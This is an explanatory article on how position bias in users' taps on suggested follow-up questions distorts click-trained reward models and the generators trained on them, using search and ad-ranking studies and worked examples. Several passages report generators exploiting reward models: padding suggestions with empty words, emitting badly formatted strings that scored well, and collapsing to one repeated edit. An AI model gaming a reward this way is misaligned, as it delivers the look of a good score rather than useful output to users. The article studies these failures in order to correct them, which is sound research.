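# Position bias in click data and what it teaches a reward model

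## How clicks become training labels for a reward model

Position bias is the part of an item's click rate that comes from its place in a list rather than its content. People click items near the top more often than their content warrants. This has long been a problem for search engines, and it now affects AI assistants too, because their developers use clicks as training data. The developers treat each click as evidence that the user preferred one item to another, so any position bias in the clicks carries over to these preferences. They then use many thousands of the preferences to train a reward model, which scores each candidate output.

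Take one case. A user asks an assistant how to repot a monstera. Under the answer, the app displays three follow-up questions that the user can tap instead of typing:

- A: Which soil mix should I use?
- B: How often should I water it after repotting?
- C: How can I tell whether the roots are rotting?

The user taps B. The assistant answers the question, and the app logs the conversation so far, the three suggestions, their order and the tap.

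Several large products work this way. *From Clicks to Preference* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteDance's assistant Cici, where a language model writes an ordered list of three suggestions for continuing the conversation. After a user makes a picture in Alibaba's Qwen App, the app suggests edits, such as changing the colour of a hat. Each record there contains the current image, the user's request, the intent behind it, the three displayed suggestions and the one the user tapped (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *What to Edit Next*).

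### Scores from comparisons

A reward model takes a context and one candidate output and returns a numerical score. The Qwen App version is an 8-billion-parameter network that reads images and text. It receives the image, the request, the intent and a single suggestion. A suggestion such as "How often should I water it after repotting?" has no true score, so developers use comparisons between suggestions and need a rule that relates those comparisons to scores.

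The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It assumes that item i beats item j with probability

sigmoid(r_i − r_j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)),

where r_i and r_j are the two scores. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose B has a score of 1.4 and A a score of 0.4. The gap is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 1 / 1.368 = 0.73, so B should win 73% of the time. A gap of 0 means a coin toss and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the gap counts: scores of 101.4 and 100.4 would give the same 73%.

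Training runs the rule backwards. Each training example names a winner w and a loser l, and the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

−log sigmoid(r_w − r_l).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If B's score is 1 higher than A's and B wins, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If A wins instead, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the other outcome, so a pair that the model already predicts correctly and with confidence hardly changes the scores.

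Suppose the same two suggestions are compared a hundred times and B wins 73 times. The average loss is then lowest when the gap between their scores equals log(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. The reward model therefore reproduces how often B won, but the calculation doesn't take into account why.

Yin and colleagues argue that a single number per suggestion is too crude because users' choices vary, so they also trained a reward model that returns a mean and a spread for each suggestion. Their formula divides the gap between the means by a factor that grows with the two spreads. With both spreads at 1, a gap of 1 predicts a win about 68% of the time, instead of 73% without the spreads. The model therefore makes less confident predictions where the data are noisy. This does not correct a consistent bias in the clicks, because the model treats a consistent bias as a preference rather than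 as noise.

### From scores to a generator

Developers use the trained reward model's scores in place of users' judgments to train the generator, the language model that writes the suggestions. They run the generator on many logged contexts, score its outputs, and adjust it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and both the Cici and the Qwen App teams use a version of it called Group Relative Policy Optimization. In the Qwen App system, the generator writes eight lists for the same context, each with about six suggestions. The reward for a list is the average score of its suggestions. The training program subtracts the mean of the eight rewards from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation, so training favors a list only if its reward is above the mean.

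A generator trained in this way will learn from the reward model's errors as well as from what it gets right. Developers therefore usually add a penalty that grows as the generator drifts from its starting version. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this penalty as part of the standard method. Developers may also add separate rewards for format, length or variety. When Yin and colleagues removed a reward that kept their generator close to its starting point, it sometimes produced badly formatted strings that scored well but were useless as suggestions. A penalty on drift only limits how far the generator moves, so if the scores are skewed, the generator still moves in the skewed direction.

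Some developers leave out the reward model and train the generator directly on the pairs, using Direct Preference Optimization. Min, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this at Baidu in *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search*. Baidu's assistant displays three suggestions in one task and eight in another. Distorted labels still harm the generator under this method, but they do so directly rather than through a reward model.

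### Why developers use clicks

A company could instead pay people to compare outputs, or interrupt its users to ask for ratings. Wang and colleagues call this explicit feedback and object that it is expensive and scales badly. Implicit feedback comes from what users do in the course of other tasks, such as clicking, copying or skipping, so it accumulates without anyone having to label anything.

Wang and colleagues give no cost figures, but the amounts of data differ greatly. The Cici team compiled 950,000 preference pairs over seven weeks, and the Qwen App team began with 663,926 requests in which a user had tapped a suggestion. The Qwen App team also had eight experts supply 800 judgments of individual suggestions for each version of the system, enough to compare a few versions but far too few to train a reward model.

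Zhang and colleagues kept only 232,293 of those 663,926 requests after a first round of cleaning. More than half of the discarded requests came from sessions that had already contributed a record. Min and colleagues complain that collecting enough fresh clicks takes time and money. Fresh clicks are needed partly because the logged clicks were on suggestions from an earlier generator, and each round of training changes what the generator writes.

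Clicks also come from users rather than reviewers. The Qwen App team first trained its generator on a table, checked by human reviewers, of sensible next edits for each kind of request. Online feedback then showed that an edit could be appropriate by the table and still not be the one people wanted. Reviewers can judge whether a suggestion makes sense, but only the user can show which of three sensible suggestions they want at that moment, and a tap does so at least roughly. A tap is also the outcome the product team wants. The stated objective at Cici is to maximise the chance that the user taps any of the three.

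### What a click leaves out

Someone paid to compare two answers reads both and picks the better one, which marks the other as worse. The monstera owner clicked one question without saying the other two were worse, and may have found all three interesting but watering the most urgent. Yin and colleagues state that a click on one suggestion carries no signal about the quality of the others shown, and that people often click what is good enough rather than what is best.

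Wang and colleagues put the missing loser into a formula. Let Y* be 1 if the user likes an output and 0 if not, and let T be 1 if the user is disposed to act on such an output and 0 if not. The log contains only the product,

Y = Y* · T.

A 1 in the log means the user must have both liked the output and acted on it, but a 0 could mean that the user disliked the output or that they liked it and did nothing. How often people like an output without acting on it also varies. In their example, people copy a good answer to a factual question into their notes but rarely copy anything from a casual chat, however much they enjoy it. Their experiments start from data sets of explicit ratings and simulate users who don't act on outputs they like, so they are better evidence that the problem can occur than of how large it is in any real log. Their formula also covers only single answers. In a list where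 one tap ends the choice, a 0 is even harder to interpret, because a user who taps B usually doesn't tap A or C, whatever they think of those options.

The log also doesn't record examination, which is whether the user looked at an item. It would be the same whether our gardener read A, decided that the soil was fine, and went on to B, or read A and B, tapped B, and never reached C.

A tap is also a choice among very few suggestions, which the logging policy (the system in use at the time) selected and ordered. A tap on B ranks it only against A and C. If the gardener would have much preferred a fourth question that the app never displayed, the data doesn't record that preference. Click data also records little about failures. The Qwen App data set contained only requests with a tap, so lists that users ignored entirely were gone before anyone built pairs.

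Finally, the user taps before seeing the result, so a click records how appealing a suggestion looked. An appealing suggestion can still be impossible to carry out, which is why Zhang and colleagues added a separate check against the image.

### Raw pairs

The Bradley–Terry loss needs a loser for every winner, and the log does not supply one, so developers have to infer it. The simplest inference is that the clicked item beats every unclicked item in the same list. Any training example that sets a clicked item above an unclicked one from its list is a click-derived preference pair, and the pairs that this simplest rule produces, with no attention to position, are raw pairs. The monstera record yields two:

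- context, winner B, loser A
- context, winner B, loser C

With eight suggestions on display, one tap would yield seven.

These two examples look equally good in the data set, but B's win over A is better evidence of the gardener's preference. A stood above B, so the gardener had probably read it, whereas B may have beaten C only because the gardener stopped reading before reaching C. The two cases differ only in display order, which is in the log but not in the training example, which contains just a context, a winner and a loser. The reward model then scores one suggestion at a time, again without its position. So if items near the top win more often because they are near the top, the model can fit that pattern only through the scores it gives to their content.

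In a made-up example, suppose 100 users each see three suggestions that appeal to them equally. Position alone decides which one they tap, and 50 tap the top suggestion, 30 the middle one and 20 the bottom one.

| Position of the tap | Users | Raw pairs won by the higher item | Raw pairs won by the lower item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Middle | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Bottom | 20 | 0 | 40 |
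| Total | 100 | 130 | 70 |

The higher item wins 65% of the comparisons, even though the users had no preferences. The split would have been 50–50 if the taps had fallen evenly on the three positions. A developer who had not kept the positions would see no sign of this bias in the 200 finished pairs.

Yin and colleagues on the Cici team noticed that users tapped the first suggestion more often than the others. They therefore rejected raw pairs of tapped and untapped suggestions, and kept only those in which the user had passed over an earlier suggestion to reach the one they tapped. Zhang and colleagues later rejected raw pairs at Qwen App too.

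In AI research, "position bias" can also mean the tendency of language models acting as judges to favour the first or the second answer in a prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found this bias to be strong in every judge it tested, while *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found it almost gone from the judges of 2026. The position bias in click data is different because it comes from human users and is in the labels before any training starts.

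## Why people click what is shown first

The generator may write its best suggestion first, so a log with more taps on the first suggestion does not prove a position bias. If the three monstera questions are equally good and users still tap the top one most, there are three common explanations, which lead to different predictions.

Users may click lower items less often because they never look at them. If that is the only reason, clicks should decline down the list only as fast as the share of users who look at each item. Two equally good items that a user has read should then be equally likely to be clicked, whatever their positions.

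Users may also read every item but favor the first ones because they trust the system to put good items first, which is called trust bias. In that case, higher items should get more clicks even among those the user has read, and the gap should shrink if users lose that trust.

Or users may have read from the top and stopped at the first item that was good enough. Clicks on a lower item then depend on the items above it, because a user who finds one of those good enough doesn't read further.

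*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) lists only exposure and trust as causes of position bias. It leaves out stopping early, which is easy to confuse with failing to notice the later items, since both leave those items unread. Changing the quality of the first item can distinguish the two, because a user's decision to stop there depends on how good it is. The distinction matters for assistants because a user can easily miss the ninth link on a search page but is unlikely to miss the second of three short questions.

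### Swapping Google's top two results

Later work on trust bias builds on an experiment by Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), reported in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*. They asked students at Cornell University to answer ten questions with Google while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. One task was to find the home page of Michael Jordan, the statistician. A results page usually had ten links, each with a title and a short extract.

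In the first phase, the 29 students with usable recordings looked at the first and second results on almost the same share of pages, but their first click was on the top result far more often. Failure to look at the second result therefore seemed a poor explanation for the gap in first clicks, but Google might have put the better result first.

The researchers recruited 22 more students and split them into three groups. One group saw Google's results in their original order, another saw the top two swapped, and the third saw the whole page in reverse order. None of the students suspected that the results had been altered. The researchers then had separate judges, deliberately chosen without special training, rank the results by how promising the titles and extracts looked. When two judges both preferred one of two results over the other, they chose the same one 82.5% of the time.

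*Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2006) reprints the main counts, shown in the first four rows below. The last row totals the pages on which the judges rated the two results equal.

| Order | Better result | Pages | Clicks on the upper result | Clicks on the lower result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's | Upper | 36 | 20 | 2 |
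| Google's | Lower | 20 | 7 | 4 |
| Swapped | Upper | 28 | 16 | 2 |
| Swapped | Lower | 36 | 12 | 9 |
| Both orders | Neither | 79 | 20 | 4 |

"Upper" and "lower" refer to positions on the screen, so in the swapped condition the upper result is the one Google ranked second. The 2005 table only numbers the links, but in a longer 2007 account, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues label them as the top two presented links.

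The fourth row covers pages where the top two results were swapped, putting the better one second. Students clicked the worse result on 12 of the 36 pages and the better one on 9. Radlinski and Joachims write that users "still clicked predominantly" on the top result, which is too strong for 12 against 9. On 17 pages, the student clicked neither.

In the swapped condition, students clicked a result more often when it came first, whether it was the better or the worse of the two. They clicked the better result on 57% of pages when it came first and on 25% when it came second. For the worse result, those rates were 33% and 7%. Where the judges saw no difference between the two, the upper result got 20 clicks and the lower one got 4.

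Joachims and colleagues tested the swapped condition using only the pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the two results. Students clicked the better result on 15 of 16 pages when it was on top, but on only 7 of 17 when it was below (p = 0.003). The test treats every page as independent, but the pages came from a few students who each contributed many, so the true uncertainty is larger.

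### Was it trust?

The 2005 paper concluded that users have "substantial trust" in the search engine's ability to judge relevance. In 2007, Joachims and colleagues concluded only that position had a substantial influence on clicks, and conjectured that trust was the reason.

The eye tracker recorded a look at the second result before only 56.8% of clicks on the first, and a look at the third before only 30.2%. It missed some looks, since it recorded a look at the first result before only 90.6% of those clicks. Even so, many students seem to have clicked the first result without reading the second. Trust could explain this, but so could stopping at the first result that is good enough. Students looked at the top two results almost equally often overall, but that doesn't rule out the second explanation, because the overall figures include pages on which they passed over the first link.

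The students generally read downwards, but they skipped some results and often glanced at the one just below the result they clicked. Before a click on the third result, they had looked at the first 73.9% of the time, the second 82.6% and the fourth 47.8%.

Content still mattered a good deal. When the researchers reversed the order of all the results on the page, the average position of a click moved from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. Students also clicked results that the judges ranked lower, with the average rank going from 2.10 to 2.45, where 1 is the best. A click therefore depends partly on what else is on the page.

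Position effects also appeared outside the laboratory. Radlinski and Joachims ran a search engine for arXiv, an archive of academic papers. The search engine's users did not know about the experiment. They clicked the fifth result for about 5% of queries. When the researchers moved the fiftieth result to first or second place, users clicked it more than 5% of the time.

The researchers had no relevance judgments here and assumed that the fiftieth result was usually worse than the top few. The clicks support this assumption, because the fiftieth result drew significantly fewer clicks as the lower of two neighbouring results than one of the original top five did in the same position. Users noticed the drop in quality, but placing a result at the top increased its clicks by more than the lower quality reduced them.

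### Three models of a click

A click model is a formula for the chance that a user clicks an item, given what it is and where it stands. The simplest is the position-based model. It multiplies the chance that the user examines position k, written θ_k, by the chance that the item appeals to a user who examines it, written γ:

P(click) = θ_k × γ.

Suppose the monstera questions have an appeal of 0.3 for A (soil), 0.4 for B (watering) and 0.3 for C (rot), and users always examine the first position, examine the second 70% of the time and the third 42% of the time. A then gets a tap with probability 0.30, B with 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and C with 0.3 × 0.42 = 0.13. A gets the most taps even though B is the most appealing question.

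The cascade model describes a user who reads from the top and takes the first appealing item. To tap the item at position k, the user must have rejected everything above it:

P(click at k) = γ_k × (1 − γ_1) × … × (1 − γ_{k−1}).

For the same list, the cascade model gives tap rates of 0.30 for A, 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for B and 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.13 for C. The position-based model gave the same numbers, so tap rates from this list alone cannot distinguish the two models. If we replace A with a dull question whose appeal is 0.1, B stays at 0.28 under the position-based model, because users examine the second position as often as before. Under the cascade model, B rises to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, because fewer users stop before reaching it.

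If stopping early is the main cause of position bias, as in the cascade model, the bias should get worse as an assistant's suggestions get better. When three suggestions each have an appeal of 0.1, the top one gets 37% of the taps and the bottom one 30%. When each has an appeal of 0.4, the shares from top to bottom are 51%, 31% and 18%, close to the made-up 50–30–20 split in the previous section.

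Neither formula allows for a user who examines an item, would normally reject it, and clicks it anyway because it is on top. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, added this possibility to the position-based model. In their version γ is the chance that the item is relevant. A user who examines a relevant item at position k clicks it with probability ε⁺_k, and a user who examines an irrelevant one clicks it with probability ε⁻_k. Then

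P(click) = θ_k × [ε⁺_k × γ + ε⁻_k × (1 − γ)].

Collecting the terms that contain γ gives the shorter form that Oosterhuis (2023), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback*, uses:

P(click) = α_k × γ + β_k,

with α_k = θ_k × (ε⁺_k − ε⁻_k) and β_k = θ_k × ε⁻_k. The number β_k is the chance of a click on an item with no relevance at all, and α_k is how much full relevance adds to it. If β_k is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to the position-based model.

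Oosterhuis simulated users with the following values, which he based on the findings of Agarwal and colleagues.

| Position | α_k | β_k: click on an irrelevant item | α_k + β_k: click on a relevant item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

With these values, an irrelevant item in first place gets as many clicks as a relevant item in fourth. Moving from fifth place to first raises a relevant item's click rate from 0.60 to 1.00 and an irrelevant item's from 0.08 to 0.65. If A has a relevance of 0.3 and B of 0.4, whichever is shown first gets many more clicks. With A first, the click rates are 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.65 = 0.76 for A and 0.53 × 0.4 + 0.26 = 0.47 for B. With B first, they are 0.79 for B and 0.42 for A.

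The rates add up to more than 1 because the model lets a user click several items. They don't apply to an app that lets a user pick only one, but they show how a top position can help bad items more than good ones.

Agarwal and colleagues found this pattern in click logs from Gmail and Google Drive searches. Most of the noise came from users treating irrelevant results near the top as relevant. They judged relevant results fairly accurately, even lower down. The Cornell counts are consistent with this pattern. In the swapped condition, first place multiplied the click rate of the better result by 2.3 and that of the worse result by 4.7, whereas the position-based model predicts the same factor for both. But the 4.7 is weak support because it rests on just two clicks on the worse result in second place.

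The name "trust bias" also implies a cause that the model can't establish. Agarwal and colleagues inferred relevance from clicks and from features of the results, and didn't ask users what they trusted. Users who click the first plausible result to save time would also raise β_1.

### Which model fits best

Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the order of results on a major search engine and compared four explanations of the clicks that followed. The cascade model best explained position bias in the early ranks. Simpler models fitted poorly, whether they assumed that attention decays down the page or that some users click the first result indiscriminately. The latter assumption is a crude form of trust bias. The trust-bias model with α_k and β_k came eleven years later, so this comparison did not test it.

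The cascade model predicts more clicks on a good result when the result directly above it is poor. But in the arXiv experiment, Radlinski and Joachims found slightly fewer when they put the fiftieth result there. They suggest that a very bad result makes users give up on the list. The effect was much smaller than that of the clicked result's own quality. The students' lowered standards on the reversed page also don't fit the model's assumption that each item has a fixed appeal.

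Later work at Google nevertheless kept the position-based model. In *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018) randomly reordered email and file search results, either by shuffling several at once or by swapping neighbours. The two methods gave closely matching estimates of how often users examine each position, as they should if examination depends on position alone. So the cascade model may better describe how people search the web, but the position-based model was accurate enough for these email and file searches. It is also easier to use for correcting clicks because it has a separate term for position.

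### From ten links to three suggestions

The most obvious reason people don't look at an option is that they have to scroll to see it. In the Cornell study, students' attention dropped sharply after the sixth result, where they usually had to start scrolling. Three short suggested questions normally fit on one screen, so a similar drop shouldn't happen unless the app puts them in a row that runs off the edge of a phone.

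But an item can be on the screen without the user reading it. The second and third Google results were also visible without scrolling, yet students often clicked the first without a recorded look at either. A suggestion of a few words takes less effort to read than a search result's title, extract and address, so the Google figures probably overstate how often users miss a suggestion.

Trust may also be a weaker reason to click the first of three follow-up questions than the first search result. People know from years of experience that search engines are designed to put the best result first, but it's less clear that they see the first follow-up question as the recommended one.

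Stopping early seems the most likely to carry over from search to suggestions. Someone looking for a graduate housing page wants a specific page and will keep reading until they find it. The monstera owner may be happy to continue the conversation in any of three directions, so the first suggestion is often good enough. Tapping a suggestion also ends the choice, as the cascade model assumes, whereas a searcher can go back and try another link.

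In their email experiment, Wang and colleagues at Google shuffled only the top three results, so the 
list is closer in length to a set of three suggestions. They scored each click by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. If position alone decided the clicks, shuffling would leave the average score unchanged, because users would keep clicking the same positions. The average score fell by 13.94%, so users did click good results that had been moved down. In file search, where the researchers shuffled the top five results, it fell by 31.04%.

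Randomly swapping only the top two results lowered the average by 6.80% in email and 12.44% in files, while swapping the second and third had no statistically detectable effect in either. But people searching their email often want one particular message, so they have more reason to read on than someone choosing a follow-up question.

The Cici team saw extra taps on the first suggestion, but, as in the first phase of the Google study, the best item may simply have come first. Showing the same three suggestions in random order would separate the effect of order from that of content. To test for early stopping, the developers could keep B in second place and vary the quality of the suggestion above it. If users stop at the first good enough item, B should get more taps when the first suggestion is worse.

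## What a reward model learns from unfiltered clicks

Trust, early stopping and inattention can all increase taps on the first suggestion, and the raw pairs include the extra taps whatever their cause. How badly these taps mislead a reward model depends on how strong the effect is and which suggestions usually come first. A worked example shows how these two factors combine. It assumes a simple kind of user and uses invented numbers, so it doesn't measure the effect in any real product.

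### Adding position to the choice

Suppose that a user taps exactly one suggestion in each list. Suggestion i has an appeal, u_i, and position k adds a position offset, b_k, to the appeal of whatever appears there. The chance that the user taps i is proportional to

exp(u_i + b_pos(i)),

where pos(i) is the position of i. Dividing by the sum of this expression over the whole list gives the probability itself. If the offset of first place is 1.5 higher than that of second place, the upper of two equally appealing suggestions gets 82% of their taps.

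*Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (Dzhoha, Vlasov and colleagues, 2024) applies the same model, in different notation, to shoppers at the online retailer Zalando. In it, the probability that a shopper chooses an item is proportional to the item's relevance multiplied by the chance that the shopper notices its position. The logarithm of this product is the sum u_i + b_k.

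A raw pair comparing i with j exists only if the user tapped one of them. In the ratio of their two chances, the sum over the list cancels, and so does everything about the third suggestion. Given that the user tapped i or j, i therefore wins with probability

sigmoid(u_i − u_j + b_pos(i) − b_pos(j)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the two offsets added. A developer could also add the offsets to the loss, but the usual loss includes only the scores r_i and r_j. So if i and j always appear in the same two positions, the reward model learns the true gap plus the difference between the offsets.

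### The same two questions in different orders

In the monstera example, the watering question B scored 1 higher than the soil question A, so users who chose on content alone would pick B 73% of the time. Suppose the app shows only these two questions, and first place has an offset 1.5 higher than second place. When B comes first, the gap in the formula is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and users pick B 92% of the time. When B comes second, the gap is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and they pick B 38% of the time.

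If the order varies, the training data mix the two cases, and the model fits the average of the two win rates, not the average of the two gaps. When B is first half the time, it wins (92% + 38%) / 2 = 65% of the comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of log(65/35), or 0.62.

| How often B comes first | Comparisons that B wins | Learned gap (true gap: 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 92% | 2.5 |
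| 90% of the time | 87% | 1.90 |
| Half the time, at random | 65% | 0.62 |
| Never | 38% | −0.5 |

The Cici team's filter would change all four learned gaps but wouldn't bring any of them to 1. Without the filter, the reward model ranks B below A if B comes first less than about 22% of the time. If B comes first about 65% of the time, the two errors happen to cancel and the learned gap is correct.

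When the order of suggestions is random, position bias acts as noise. The better suggestion still wins more than half of the comparisons, however large the offsets, but by a smaller margin than it would without the bias, so developers need more pairs to detect a given difference. The harm to the generator is probably small, because a method like the Qwen App team's divides rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels any uniform shrinkage. The shrinkage isn't quite uniform, though, because larger gaps lose proportionally less. A true gap of 3 becomes 2.2, while a gap of 1 becomes 0.62.

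With a fixed order, more data doesn't help, because even a million taps would only give a more precise estimate of −0.5. The usual test doesn't help either, because developers run it on pairs held out from the same log. If B always comes second, a reward model that wrongly prefers A agrees with 62% of those pairs, so it scores higher than one that correctly prefers B, which agrees with 38%.

An offset difference of 1.5 is large, but the Cornell students' clicks show a similar one. On Google results that the judges rated equal, their clicks split 20 to 4, which gives log(20/4) = 1.6. The made-up 50–30–20 split from earlier gives a difference of only 0.5 between first and second place. With that offset difference, if B always came second, the model would still learn a gap of about 0.5, which is half the true value but has the right sign.

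Giving each position one fixed offset is also a simplification, because real offsets probably depend on the content as well as the position. In the cascade model, the top suggestion's advantage over the next one is −log(1 − γ), where γ is the top suggestion's appeal. An appeal of 0.1 gives an advantage of about 0.1, and an appeal of 0.4 gives about 0.5. First place therefore helps good suggestions more in this model, whereas trust bias helps weak ones more.

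### From order to wording

A real assistant rarely shows the same two suggestions twice, because the generator writes new ones for each conversation. The reward model has to generalise from the wording of some suggestions to that of others, so it matters which kinds of suggestion tend to come first.

Suppose users don't care about length, but the generator puts the short question before the long one 80% of the time. With an offset difference of 1.5, the short question wins 82% of comparisons when it comes first and 18% when it comes second, or 69% overall. A reward model trained on these pairs scores short questions 0.8 higher than long ones, because length predicts position and position affects which question wins.

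Length and position vary together here, so a model that has only one of them attributes the effects of both to it. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2022) trace this confounding through a causal diagram in *Unbiased Top-k Learning to Rank with Causal Likelihood Decomposition*. A search result's features affect clicks directly, because users click what appeals to them. They also affect clicks indirectly, because the logging policy uses them to choose the result's position, which affects whether users examine it. A model trained on the clicks alone learns the combined effect. If the logging policy always puts a given result in the same position, the log contains no clicks on that result in other positions for comparison.

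Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2026), in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank*, make the same point in terms of regression. If a model leaves out position, the effect of position goes into the error term, the part of the clicks that the model doesn't explain. Regression gives correct estimates only if the error is unrelated to the features, but here they are related because the logging policy uses the features to set positions. Suppose each extra word adds w to a suggestion's appeal and c to its average position offset, because the generator tends to put wordier suggestions higher. The model then learns an effect of roughly w + c per word.

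Islam and colleagues complain that researchers usually test corrections for position bias on weak logging policies, where they can treat position as independent of relevance. Real systems often have strong policies, which put relevant items first. This isn't entirely bad for a reward model, because if the generator usually writes the better suggestion first, position bias exaggerates a preference that users do have (top row of the table). The reward model goes wrong when the order depends on something users don't care about.

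In an assistant, a suggestion's position may correlate with how closely it follows the user's question. A language model asked for three follow-up questions may start with the most obvious one and then move to less closely related ones, or it may open with a stock phrase. A reward model trained on raw pairs would then overrate obvious questions and stock phrases. This is a guess about how language models write, but developers can check it by comparing the length, phrasing and subject of the suggestions in each position.

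Chance plays a larger part at Qwen App, because the generator writes about six suggestions and the app draws three at random. Zhang and colleagues describe the draw but not the order in which the app displays the three. If the app displays them in the order it drew them, position is independent of content. If it keeps the generator's order, earlier suggestions always appear above later ones. The lists used to fine-tune the generator followed a predefined order by type of edit, so in that case some types would regularly appear above others.

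Reward models trained on clicks pick up surface features. Yin and colleagues' model gave "Make it more specific to a particular type of computer" a score of 3.34, but gave "Can you focus on a particular type of computer?" only 0.14. In another conversation, replacing "specific" with "concrete" cut a score from 2.34 to 1.22. Zhang and colleagues padded ten suggestions with words that didn't change the edit, and their reward model scored the padded version higher all ten times.

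Both teams had filtered their pairs, so these results aren't evidence of what a reward model learns from raw pairs. Yin and colleagues also think their model's tendencies reflect what many users really prefer. But if small differences in wording can change a score this much, a reward model could just as easily learn to favor the wording that usually comes first.

### The same problem in ad banners

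*Ranking metrics on non-shuffled traffic* (Gilotte, 2019) described the problem for pairs before assistants were trained on them. Gilotte worked at Criteo, an advertising company whose banners show several products at once. Criteo wanted to use old logs to compare product-scoring models, because live tests are slow and a bad model can cost money.

A common measure for this is pairwise disagreement. Each pair has a clicked product and an unclicked one from the same banner, and the measure is the share of pairs in which the model gives the clicked product the lower score. A perfect model gets 0, and random guessing gets 0.5. The pairs are raw and are used for testing instead of training.

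Gilotte pointed out that a model scores better on this measure when it prefers whichever of two products won more of their comparisons. That product may have won more only because the logging policy put it in a better position more often, so the model with the lowest disagreement doesn't necessarily put the best product first. The Bradley–Terry loss has the same weakness, because it also depends on which item won and not on where the items were.

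Criteo displayed a small share of its banners in random order, which gave Gilotte a fair basis for comparison. He tested about 40 models on both ordinary and shuffled banners. The models' disagreement on ordinary banners correlated only weakly with their disagreement on shuffled ones, so someone using the ordinary logs to choose a model could easily have chosen a bad one.

He then proposed another way to pick the loser that relies on Criteo's logging policy being partly random. For each click, the method draws a second ordering of the same products from the logging policy. The loser is the product that lands in the clicked position the second time, so both products are compared in the same position. This measure agreed reasonably well with the shuffled banners, but it needed two to three times as many samples as ordinary pairwise disagreement for the same precision. If the logging policy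 nearly always produces the same order, the second draw usually puts the clicked product back in its original position, leaving no pair to compare.

### How the feedback loop works

Yin and colleagues end their paper by describing a "virtuous cycle" in which better generators produce better data for the next round of training. The same cycle can also carry position bias into later rounds. Users tap early suggestions too often, so the reward model overrates whatever those suggestions have in common. Reinforcement learning then trains the generator to write more suggestions of that kind, which users tap in the next round.

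Developers can't easily escape the cycle by keeping an old reward model. Yin and colleagues found that a Bradley–Terry reward model was 58.6% accurate on pairs from a newly trained generator, compared with 67.5% on pairs from the earlier generator in the same week.

Whether the error grows depends on whether the scores also affect display order. The Qwen App team rewards a list for its average score, which is the same in any order. If the reward model overrates short questions, training on that average produces more short questions but doesn't push them to the top. Once all three suggestions are short, the questions in each new pair barely differ in length, so the pairs contain little evidence about it either way. The generator keeps producing too many short questions, but the error doesn't grow.

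Scores do affect the order if an app generates many candidates and displays the highest-scoring ones first. Yin and colleagues tested a similar method. The generator writes 50 candidates for each conversation, the reward model ranks them, and the developers fine-tune the generator on the best three after removing duplicates. If the training lists keep that ranking, the generator learns to write the highest-scoring suggestion first.

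In the example with short and long questions, users liked both equally, but the reward model scored short ones 0.8 higher. If the app now sorts by score, the short question always comes first and wins 82% of the comparisons. A new reward model trained on those taps then learns a gap of 1.5, almost double the original error. After that round the error stops growing, because the short question already comes first every time.

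Sorting can also make a wrong ranking permanent, because the initial order alone determines whether A or B stays first. If B starts below A, the reward model learns a gap of −0.5, the app keeps B second, and the next round of taps gives −0.5 again. If B starts above A, the reward model learns a gap of 2.5 and B stays first.

B can get stuck in second place only if the offset difference is larger than the true gap. With an offset difference of 0.5, B would win 62% of the comparisons even from second place, and the app would move it up at the next sort. So the loop is most likely to lock in a wrong order when suggestions have similar appeal, which is also when the order matters least.

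### Evidence for the loop

Experiments with assistants give direct evidence that a reward model's errors reach the generator. When Zhang and colleagues trained their generator to please the click model without a reward for brevity, its suggestions grew from an average of 11.9 Chinese characters to 17.0, mostly through padding. In a stress test with the click model as the only learned reward, the generator came to offer essentially the same edit for almost every image. These reward models were trained on filtered pairs, so the results don't show that position caused the errors.

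In *Nudging Neural Click Prediction Models to Pay Attention to Position*, Karra Taniskidou, Zhao and colleagues at Amazon (2023) simulated the step from scores back to clicks. They used 1,000 made-up items and a page with five positions. Simulated users clicked each item independently with probability sigmoid(appeal + offset), where the offset fell by 1 with each position down the page.

In the first round, the researchers placed the items at random and trained a model on the clicks. They then used that model to rank the items for a second round. The top-ranked fifth always appeared in first position, the next fifth in second, and so on. A new model trained without position data exaggerated the effect of the items' features. Among items with the same true appeal, it gave higher scores to those that had appeared higher on the page.

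A simple model that also received the positions recovered the true values well, but a more flexible neural network still showed some of the bias. The researchers acknowledge that the setup is deliberately extreme, although an app that sorts strictly by score would come close to it.

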